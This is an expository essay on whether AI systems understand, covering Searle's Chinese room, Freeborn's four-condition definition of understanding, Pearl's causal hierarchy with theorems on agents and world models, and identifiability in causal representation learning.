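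According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle finds it implausible that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could form a system that does by adding "bits of paper". He also warns that his stomach can be described as processing information, so the reply might force us to say that stomachs understand. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that Searle's remark about paper showed that he had misunderstood the reply. The reply's defenders are talking about a vast process that the man carries out, and they can deny that a person understands everything that some process inside him understands.

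Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle points out that they have already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since it concerns only the man.

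Searle accepted that machines can understand, because he thought brains are machines that do. He thought Martians made of different stuff might understand too. But he claimed that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding, whatever it runs on.

Requiring experience makes most sense when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it. Even here, Chen and colleagues suggest, experience may be necessary only to acquire the right internal model, and the understanding would consist in that model. It is much less clear why anyone would need a particular experience to understand how objects fall. There is also no accepted way to measure experience, and people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand.

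### What an imagined case can settle

Block's table is a good counterexample to a definition because a definition has to hold in every possible case. But a merely possible case is not evidence about how any actual machine works, so researchers have to examine a language model to find out whether it resembles the table. Similarly, the octopus shows what might follow if a system had only text to learn from, and whether that applies to a given system depends on how it was trained.

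These cases also depend on people's reactions, which differ. Searle found it obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, while his opponents did not. Reactions may be unreliable when the case is hard to picture. A language model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each piece of a word does roughly 100 billion multiplications per piece. A man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce one piece. When people imagine Searle's room, they picture someone leafing through a book, so their reaction is probably weak evidence about a process on this scale.

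Imagined cases are more useful for working out which facts someone cares about. Chen and colleagues suggest that these facts can reasonably vary with the person's purpose. People who use an AI system as a tool may care only about its abilities. Researchers who want to learn chess strategy from a program need to know about its internal model. A patient may care whether an AI therapist has the right history or any experience.

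### Freeborn's definition

To judge actual systems, researchers need a definition they can check. Freeborn spells his out in four conditions and deliberately leaves out consciousness and language. A system S understands a property p of a target T to the extent that it meets them:

- **Adequate model:** S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
- **Tracking:** M systematically tracks p without memorizing it.
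- **Bridge principles:** stable rules connect the elements of M to the elements of T.
- **Derivation:** S can use M to derive at least approximately correct predictions about p.

Freeborn illustrates this with a physics student who has a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive substance. The property is how many nuclei remain at each moment. Her model is the equation

dN/dt = −λN

where N is the expected number of nuclei left, t is the time and λ is the rate of decay. In words, the more nuclei there are, the faster the number falls. The bridge principles tell her that t is the time on the laboratory clock and that she can get λ from the half-life, which is about two and a half minutes. She can then derive that about a quarter of the nuclei will remain after five minutes. The model is adequate even though real nuclei decay at random, because it only has to be accurate enough for her purpose.

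In an AI system, the bridge principles include the steps that turn the world into numbers for the network and turn its output back into a prediction. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and belong to what the system itself can do. Without these conditions, a researcher could make almost any machine look clever by choosing an interpretation afterwards. So if anything understands, it is usually the network together with these steps.

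### Two tests for memorizing

Freeborn's first test for memorizing comes from information theory. It compares the length of two descriptions of the same data, D. One is a bare list. The other consists of a hypothesis, H, and whatever someone would still need to recover the data from it. The hypothesis has found a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits, or binary digits, and L(D|H) is the length of what is left to describe once H is given.

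Suppose a scientist has timed 1,000 falling objects and needs 20 bits to write down each distance, so the list takes 20,000 bits. The formula for falling objects might take 200 bits, and since its predictions are slightly off, each measurement might need a 5-bit correction. The total is then 200 + 5,000 = 5,200 bits. A table such as LOOK-UP's saves nothing, because it is just the list. With 2,000 objects, the table doubles to 40,000 bits, while the formula still takes 200 bits and the total with corrections is 10,200.

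Other philosophers have made compression central to understanding. Daniel Wilkenfeld, who defended the idea in "Understanding as compression" (2019), compares himself with students who memorize a logical proof of twenty or thirty steps. A student who forgets one step may be stuck, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild the proof from the few basic facts and rules he remembers.

The compression test is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no general way to find the shortest description of what it has learned. Counting the network's weights doesn't solve the problem, since Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that networks large enough to memorize randomly assigned labels perfectly could still generalize well when trained on the real ones. Freeborn suggests a rougher check of whether the description of the system's strategy has to grow in step with the number of training examples.

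Compression isn't enough in any case. The program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs had found a very short rule for its training pictures, but the rule wasn't about wolves. Freeborn's second test is therefore robustness:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

ω is a situation, p̂(S, ω) is the system's prediction about it, and π is any change that should not matter to p. A wolf is still a wolf when the snow around it is replaced with grass, so the system has failed if its prediction changes.

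The test has two limits. A program that answers "wolf" to every picture is perfectly stable, so stability counts toward understanding only if the predictions are also correct. Somebody also has to decide which changes should not matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on what people are interested in. Two researchers who choose different changes could therefore reach different verdicts on the same system.

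### From Brahe to Newton

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, and his main example is the history of planetary astronomy. Tycho Brahe accurately recorded the position of Mars in the sky. Freeborn grants him a little understanding because he could estimate the planet's position between two observations, which requires at least the assumption that it moves smoothly. But his record grew with each night of observations, and nothing in it showed why the positions followed one another as they did.

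Johannes Kepler replaced the record with an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus. The distance of Mars from the Sun is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where a is the ellipse's average radius, e measures how far it departs from a circle, and θ is the angle Mars has travelled since its closest approach. For Mars, a is 1.52 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun and e is about 0.093, so its distance varies between 1.38 and 1.67. With a few more numbers for the tilt and timing of the orbit, and the same for the Earth, Kepler could derive as many positions as he liked.

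Kepler had to accept the ellipse as a brute fact, along with his rule relating the planets' distances to their periods. Isaac Newton derived both from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The rule for periods is easy to derive if the orbit is a circle. Gravity has to supply exactly the force that keeps the planet on the circle:

GMm/r² = mv²/r

where G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, and v is the planet's speed. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in one period T, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting this gives

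T² = 4π²r³ / GM

A planet 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth should therefore take about 1.88 years, or 687 days, to orbit it, which is what Mars takes. The same law covers moons and cannonballs. Chen and colleagues mention a similar view, rooted in the work of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that Newton's model is deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's laws follow from it.

Freeborn also trained two networks on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to Mars's changing position in the sky. It reproduced the observations and captured some real regularities, such as the times when Mars appears to go backwards, but it had no orbit from which to derive them. The other could only adjust the numbers in a model that already had planets moving round the Sun as Kepler described. It arrived at an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. Freeborn admits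 that it is debatable how much of this understanding is the network's own, since he built so much of Kepler's insight into it. However, Kepler also searched among a limited range of shapes.

### Whether the definition makes understanding too cheap

In the nineteenth century, engineers built machines that predicted tides by using wheels and pulleys to add up the effects of the Sun and Moon. Such a machine contained a compact model, its markings connected the wheels with a particular harbour, and it drew the predicted heights on paper. It seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions, but few people would say it understood the tides. Searle, who insisted that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, would have taken this as proof that the definition is wrong.

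Freeborn can reply that he isn't trying to capture the everyday meaning of "understand". He calls his account thin, and since understanding comes in degrees, the tide machine would have very little of it. This defence is fair as long as people state the target narrowly. "This machine understands the height of the tide at Liverpool" then means little more than that it contains a good predictive model. The claim misleads anyone who takes "understands" to mean that the machine can explain a tide or predict tides at a new harbour.

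The definition can also become too easy to satisfy when it is unclear what belongs to the system. Freeborn trained a small network to estimate a quantity at any point in space. The points where the quantity is zero form the surface of a doughnut. An algorithm then extracted the surface from the network's estimates, and a further calculation showed that it had one hole. Freeborn concludes that the system understands that the shape has one hole. In one footnote he describes the extraction algorithm as a tool of the human investigator, but in the next he includes it in the system. Without the algorithm, nothing in the system derives the number of holes, so the system fails his own derivation condition. Including it means that much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the algorithm.

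### Prediction without causes

Freeborn sets causation aside and mentions causal understanding only as a possible extension. This leaves a larger gap than the tide machine does. Consider a system that predicts storms from the needle of a barometer, which drops when the air pressure falls. Suppose that storms follow on 60% of the days when the needle is low, but on only 10% of days overall. The system's rule is short, and it works whatever the barometer's colour and whichever room it hangs in. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 10%. In the notation that researchers use for causes,

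P(storm | needle low) = 0.6, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.1

where "do" means that someone has set the needle from outside. A system could predict storms well from ordinary readings and have no means of telling these two cases apart.

The robustness test covers this case only if the tester knows that pushing the needle should not matter to the weather, and the tester can know that only by knowing that barometers don't cause storms. The definition doesn't mention causation, so the person applying it has to supply that causal knowledge.

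Causation also matters to the comparison between Kepler and Newton. If the Sun had twice its mass and Mars's orbit were the same size, Mars would, by Newton's formula, go round in about 486 days instead of 687. Kepler's laws don't include the Sun's mass, so Kepler could not have worked this out. Freeborn credits Newton with deriving Kepler's results from something more basic, but Newton could also work out what would happen if the cause were different.

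## Theorems on why prediction alone does not give causal understanding

Researchers write down the causal knowledge that the storm predictor lacked as a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable gets its value from its causes and from chance. For the barometer, the equations could be

pressure ← U₁,  needle ← pressure,  storm ← f(pressure, U₂)

An arrow means that the variable on the left takes its value from the right-hand side, and not the reverse. An equals sign doesn't show this direction. The equation "needle = pressure" can be rewritten as "pressure = needle", which could be misread as saying that moving the needle changes the weather. The background variables U₁ and U₂ stand for everything the model leaves unexplained.

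*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model by four parts: the background variables, the variables the model explains, a function for each of those explained variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the chance in the model comes from the background variables, because once their values are set, the functions determine everything else.

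To represent an intervention, a researcher replaces one variable's equation with a constant, here needle ← low, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The equation for storms doesn't include the needle, so the chance of a storm remains 10%.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Observation is about how one variable can be predicted from another, such as how likely a headache is to go away in people who have taken aspirin, written P(Y | X). Intervention is about what would happen if someone changed a variable, such as by giving people aspirin, written P(Y | do(X)). A counterfactual is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a person whose headache went away after taking aspirin would have recovered without it.

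A structural causal model can answer questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. For an observation, the researcher runs the model's equations unchanged. For an intervention, the researcher replaces one of the equations and then runs the model. For a counterfactual, the researcher first rules out every setting of the background variables that doesn't fit what happened, then replaces an equation and runs the model with the remaining settings, which preserve the particular circumstances of the case.

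### The same observations from different causes

Imagine two machines that each display a pair of coins, X and Y, where 1 means heads and 0 means tails. One machine tosses X and turns Y to match it. The other tosses a hidden coin, U, and turns both X and Y to match that. People who only watch will see two heads half the time and two tails half the time, whichever machine they have. In both cases

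P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1

Watching for longer doesn't help tell the two machines apart, because they give every result with the same probability. But if someone reaches in and turns X to heads, the first machine turns Y to heads as well, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. In the second machine, Y still follows the hidden coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

Confusing the two levels can lead to deaths, as an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant people in this population have, so most patients who get it are resistant.

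| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the hospital's records | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone, or no one, gets the drug | 25% | 40% |

A system that learned only the survival rates in the records would correctly predict that treated patients are more likely to live. An official who gave everyone the drug because of this prediction would reduce survival to 25%.

### What a randomized trial can't show

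Doctors could have discovered the danger with a randomized trial, which intervenes by assigning the drug at random. Bareinboim and colleagues give another example, in which even a perfect trial does not reveal everything. Each patient has a background variable, U₂, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The treatment has no effect in one version of the example and reverses each patient's outcome in the other.

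| Patient's coin | No effect, untreated | No effect, treated | Reversal, untreated | Reversal, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dies | Dies | Recovers | Dies |
| 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Dies | Recovers |

Half of the patients recover in every column, so a trial of any size would find 50% recovery in both arms, whichever version is true. Now take a patient who had the treatment and died. If the treatment has no effect, this patient would have died anyway. If it reverses outcomes, the patient would have recovered without it. In symbols,

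P(Y = 1 had X been 0 | X = 1, Y = 0)

is 0 in one version and 1 in the other. No experiment can settle which is right for this patient, because nobody can go back and withhold the treatment. With a milder illness that keeps returning, doctors could treat the same person on one occasion and not on the next, but they would have to assume that nothing else relevant had changed in between.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

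Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. They say that one level "collapses" to a lower one in a given model if every other model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. Observations would then be enough to determine the effects of interventions, or experiments enough to determine counterfactuals. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, collapse almost never happens in models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. Answering questions at one level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

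"Almost never" here means that if someone picks a structural causal model at random, using any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking one in which a level collapses is zero. A collapse is still possible, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, even though the probability of that is zero.

The machine in which Y copies X is one of the exceptions. An experimenter who sets X to each of its values finds that Y always matches it, which also determines what Y would have been on any earlier toss had X been different. But all the exceptions concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals, and observations alone never determine every effect of an intervention. For any model in which some variables depend on others, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct a rival that produces the same observations but in which a single hidden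 cause sets all the variables, as the hidden coin does.

A zero probability describes the space of models, and real systems need not be a random sample from that space. Ibeling and Icard, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), note that researchers sometimes defend an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a "negligible" set of possibilities. They also point out that experiments settle the counterfactuals in any model with no randomness. Engineers try to build light switches and computer circuits that behave this way, so such exceptions may be fairly common among manufactured things.

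The theorem also doesn't rule out learning causes from observation if people make some assumptions. Buijsman explains in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that with only two variables, independence tests can't show which one causes the other. A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose two coins show no relation to each other, but each is related to whether a bell rings. If the bell controlled the coins, they would normally be related to each other too, so the coins probably control the bell. This inference assumes that there are no hidden causes and no influences that exactly cancel out, and the observations can't confirm either assumption.

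In practice the results can be unreliable. Buijsman describes a method that uses neural networks to find the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In 100 runs on the same data, it drew one true arrow correctly 54 times and backwards 35 times.

### What an agent needs in order to cope with change

The hierarchy theorem limits what a system can learn from a given kind of data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask instead whether a system that performs well enough must have learned about causes. They study agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve some measurable payoff. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing, and its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

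"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and when the regret is zero, the model is exact.

A skipper deciding whether to sail illustrates the proof. Sailing earns 1 in calm weather and loses 4 in a storm, while staying in harbour earns 0. The skipper should therefore sail only if the chance of a storm is below 20%. A researcher wants to find p, the chance of a storm after someone pushes the barometer needle down, but can observe only the skipper's decisions.

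The researcher proposes a gamble. With probability q someone pushes the needle down, and otherwise someone forces a storm to happen. The skipper knows q but can't see the weather. The chance of a storm is then

qp + (1 − q)

When q is 0 the skipper stays in harbour. As the researcher raises q, there comes a point at which the skipper switches to sailing, and there the chance of a storm must be 0.2. Solving for p gives

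p = 1 − 0.8/q

If the skipper switches at q = 8/9, then p = 0.1. The researcher repeats this with the needle pushed up and gets the same answer, which shows that the needle does not influence storms. To recover the rest of the causal graph, the researcher changes one variable at a time and holds the others fixed.

A skipper who treats a pushed needle like a natural low reading, which signals a 60% chance of a storm, would stay in harbour at every value of q. When someone has only pushed the needle, sailing would earn 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so this skipper has a regret of 0.5. An agent that doesn't know the causes will therefore incur regret under some changes to its environment.

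Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that did equally well under all such changes would need similar knowledge.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable and under random mixtures of them, including interventions nobody could carry out, such as forcing a storm. The best decision has to depend on the state of the environment, and the researcher has to know the payoffs. The agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that affect its payoff, which excludes most robots and game players. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last condition, and that agents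 robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, though less.

They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) builds on this idea with a planning method that represents changes in the environment as interventions and tracks which change has probably occurred.

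Together with the hierarchy theorem, these results limit what an agent can learn from observation. If the training data fit several causal models that imply different decisions, more data of the same kind won't make the agent robust. It would have to gather a different kind of data or start with assumptions that happen to be right.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models* about agents that pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. Here the agent's actions do change the environment's state. There are finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series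 of steps or find an engineer. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The method again relies on forced choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a sticky valve opens when the robot turns it. The robot must use its first action to choose one of two goals for its next 100 attempts: the valve opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the robot's choice switches when k is around 70, the valve opens about 70% of the time.

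Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can estimate the probability P of any result of any action with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of 51 steps and at most about 0.011 with goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore encode fairly accurate predictions, even if it often fails. But nobody can extract such predictions from an agent that is perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action.

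They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered predictions were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The paper's title overstates the theorem, at least if a world model is defined as a representation that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate set of predictions about the results of actions as a world model. They say they have shown that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is still loosely defined and covers everything from predictive models to simulators.

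The extracted model also contains less causal information than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. It predicts what follows an action, but it needn't show which of two variables that change together is the cause. So an agent can be good at achieving new goals in a familiar environment without knowing enough to cope when the environment changes.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state of their environment. It shows that acting at random doesn't let an agent manage without a world model, provided that δ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that chooses between two goals by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. For agents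 that don't act at random and can see the whole state, the paper also proves a version that needs far fewer goals.

Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals are about the real states and the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. In the proof, after its first choice, such an agent can do no better than move at random until the required events happen. The proof gives it unlimited time, and a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The agent contains the right probabilities, but it is a poor example of understanding an environment because it makes one good choice and then moves at random.

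*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to the assumption that an agent could be good at every goal, which it calls "generically unattainable" in a world much larger than the agent. It proves that success on a small set of goals, which researchers can check, certifies the agent's predictions for some parts of its environment. The agent's behaviour reveals less about its predictions for the other parts. This result seems to fit real systems better, since they are often excellent at some tasks and poor at closely related ones.

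### Interventions reported in text

A language model learns by predicting text, but that text includes reports of interventions. Medical journals describe randomized trials, and people write about what happened when they pulled a lever or added salt. Learning by prediction may therefore not confine the model to the level of observation.

The objection is right that the hierarchy theorem doesn't confine language models to the first level. The models observe only words, but the words can describe interventions. A report that 25% of patients given the drug in a trial survived, compared with 40% of those not given it, supplies what the hospital's records left out. The theorem requires knowledge from the level of interventions, but the learner doesn't need to have carried them out. People learn most of what they know about medicines this way. Textbooks also contain equations, such as Newton's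 laws, from which a reader can work out counterfactuals.

Developers also train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a score for the result. Bareinboim and colleagues place this at the level of intervention. For example, a model that runs a program, changes a line and runs it again has done a small experiment.

A model may still not use what the text contains. The same training text might also say, correctly, that patients who take the drug are more likely to survive. To give good advice, a model would have to treat sentences about records differently from sentences about trials, even when the question is about a new drug that nobody has tested. A model that only repeats a trial's conclusion is like the student who memorized that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why.

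*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs. Its argument that systems can learn a good deal of the world's structure through language is about information. Richens and Everitt note that language models already scored very high on tests of causal reasoning by 2023, while researchers disagreed about whether the models reached their answers by causal reasoning. The theorems can't settle that disagreement, because it is about computation.

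### Consequences for claims of understanding

A claim that a system understands a disease is incomplete unless it specifies a level of the causal hierarchy. A high score on new patients from the same hospital is evidence that the system can predict outcomes under existing practice, but is not by itself a reason to trust its advice on whom to treat. Success in wards where the treatments have changed is much better evidence for trusting that advice. But testers can try only a few changes, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes success under all of them.

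Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model. This seems reasonable on an ability-based account of understanding, but it doesn't follow on a model-based one, because their theorem applies to any agent, however it works inside. For example, a version of Block's giant table could list the best decision for every possible change. A researcher could extract the whole causal model from it, even though the table only stores decisions and does no reasoning. Like Block's table of conversations, this one would be too big to build for a complicated environment, so robust behaviour is still good evidence of a model inside.

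Even a perfectly robust agent might be unable to answer counterfactual questions. The model that Richens and Everitt extract gives the probability of each outcome under each intervention. In the second coin example, these probabilities are the same whether the treatment does nothing or reverses every outcome. An agent could therefore make the best possible decisions about future patients without being able to say whether the treatment killed the last one. This matters because a common definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

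All these theorems also start from variables that someone has already chosen, such as whether a patient took a drug, their blood pressure and whether they survived. A system that learns from images starts with the brightness of millions of pixels, and it would have to find such variables before it could learn what causes what.

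## How causal representation learning is meant to find the variables behind the data

Causal representation learning is the attempt to find such variables, and the causal relations between them, in raw data. Researchers usually state the problem by supposing that the world is in some state, which the numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d) describe, and that a camera or another instrument turns this state into an observation:

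x = g(z)

The numbers in z are latent variables, which nobody observes directly. For a photograph of a table, they might include the positions of a hand and a cup and the brightness of a lamp, while x is the list of pixel values. The mixing function g represents the whole process that turns the scene into the stored picture. A learner gets many pictures but knows neither z nor g. It has to recover the latent variables and the structural causal model that relates them, in which the hand's position, for instance, affects the cup's.

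In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argued for trying to find the causal variables behind the data. If a finger moves and makes an object fall, many pixels change, but the only two causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the object. Moving the camera changes a single variable, yet it may change every pixel.

A machine that represented scenes by their causal variables could predict the results of actions. It could also carry knowledge from one task to another, as infants do when they apply what they know about objects to an unfamiliar toy. When its surroundings changed, it would have to relearn only what had changed.

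### Independent mechanisms

The hope of relearning only a part rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its causes. The principle assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about the others.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. A station's altitude, A, affects its average temperature, T. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, but high places are cold for the same physical reasons in both. A model can split the joint probability of altitude and temperature in two ways:

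P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Both are mathematically correct, but only P(A) P(T | A) follows the causal order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temperature at an altitude of A kilometres averages 12 − 6A degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The stations have an average altitude of 0.5 km in one country and 1.5 km in its mountainous neighbour, with a standard deviation of a third of a kilometre in each. If these quantities follow bell curves, stations that record 3 degrees have an average altitude of 1 km in the flatter country and 1.5 km in the mountainous one. The rule for estimating altitude from temperature therefore differs between the countries, but the rule for estimating temperature from altitude is the same in both. A system that has learned the causal order can keep P(T | A) in a new country and has to learn only how high the new stations are.

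Schölkopf and colleagues use the principle to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. So if a learner's candidate variables all change their behaviour whenever the environment changes slightly, they are probably the wrong variables. The hypothesis is plausible for a dimmed lamp but less so for a pandemic, which changes how people travel, work and shop all at once. Nobody can check it directly without already having the right variables.

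### Why ordinary observations are not enough

Even if the latent variables don't affect one another, the problem has no unique solution. Suppose that pictures of a ball differ only in the ball's size, z₁, and its brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

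which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Each new variable has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normals. A model that starts from u₁ and u₂, rotates them back and then draws the ball will produce exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities. No number of pictures can show which pair is right. But the two pairs behave differently when someone intervenes, because turning up u₁ makes the ball both bigger and brighter.

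Researchers call latent variables identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix them up to harmless changes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give a common version of this condition:

ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j))

where ẑⱼ is a recovered variable, π puts the true variables in some order, and ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. Listing brightness before size is harmless, and so is measuring size in inches instead of centimetres. Mixing size with brightness is not. A weaker and often more realistic condition asks only for the right blocks, so that a learner might separate the ball from its background without separating the ball's size from its brightness.

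The rotation problem arises partly because the latent variables follow a bell curve. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if g is linear, latent variables with other distributions can be identifiable. For example, two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, and the new variables are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be zero.

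This remedy fails once g can be any smooth function. For example, a person's height is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height, because people of each height are spread evenly across the percentiles. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so the two could pass for independent factors behind data on heights and weights. But so could weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. In the same way, the brightness of a single pixel could pass for one of the factors behind a picture.

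Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many transformations leave all the probabilities unchanged while mixing every variable with every other. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published similar results in 1999. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods for separating such variables, and found that the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Their theorem is about arbitrary models, and they accept that real data may have structure that the right assumption could exploit, but the learner can't get that assumption from the pictures.

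The variables behind the data are often not independent. Forks and knives tend to appear together, yet a person can move one without the other. Causal representation learning therefore looks for variables that someone could change separately, whether or not they normally vary together. Dropping the independence assumption makes it even harder to rule out rival sets of variables that fit the same data. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a linear model, data collected without interventions always fit a rival in which no latent variable affects any other.

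### Extra information that can exclude the rivals

One remedy is to watch the same system over time. Suppose the ball pictures are frames of a film in which size changes slowly and brightness flickers, with correlations between consecutive frames of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for brightness. The covariance between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is then (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. A learner that assumes the true variables change independently can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. Hyvärinen's *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, describes two methods that use change over time, each with its own assumptions about how the components behave.

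Changing environments can help in a similar way. If the lighting in a second room is less steady, brightness might have a variance of 4 instead of 1. The variances of u₁ and u₂ would then both rise to 2.5, and their covariance would go from 0 to 1.5. Only one variance changes if the scene is described by size and brightness, but both variances and the covariance change if it is described by u₁ and u₂. By the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, size and brightness are the better candidates.

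Several views of one scene provide another clue. Two photographs taken at the same moment from different angles share the objects but not the viewpoint, so whatever stays the same in both probably belongs to the objects. A pair that shows the scene before and after someone changes one thing is more informative, but such pairs are unavailable in some fields. Biologists usually destroy a cell when they measure its gene activity, so they can't measure the same cell with and without a drug. They can instead treat one dish of cells, leave another alone and compare the two populations. Much of the theory concerns how many of these unpaired interventions a learner needs.

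### One perfect intervention for each latent variable

Squires and colleagues answer the question for linear models, in which each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. The observations are x = Gz, where G is a matrix that loses no information about z, so there are at least as many observed variables as latent ones. The learner has one data set collected without interventions and several others, each collected after an intervention on a single latent variable. An intervention is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its causes but still lets it vary at random. It is soft if it changes how the variable depends on its causes without necessarily cutting it off.

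Their theorem covers any number of latent variables, d. If the learner has data from one perfect intervention on each variable, the data determine the causal graph, the strength of every arrow, the matrix G and the target of each intervention. Once a convention has fixed the variables' scales, only their order remains undetermined. With fewer than d interventions, the data are not enough to identify some models. This limit is a worst-case result, so fewer interventions might be enough for a particular model.

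They give a small example of what a missing intervention costs. Let

z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁,  z₂ = ε₂

x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂,  x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with a variance of 1. Substituting for z₁ and z₂ gives

x₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂,  x₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂

A rival model could therefore treat ε₁ and ε₂ as the latent variables, with no causal relation between them. Cutting the variance of z₂ to a quarter doesn't distinguish the two models, because it affects ε₂ the same way in both. A perfect intervention on z₁ that keeps its own noise but removes the influence of z₂ does distinguish them, because it lowers the variance of x₁ from 20 to 8. In the rival model, no intervention on ε₁ could lower that variance below 16, the amount contributed by the term 4ε₂.

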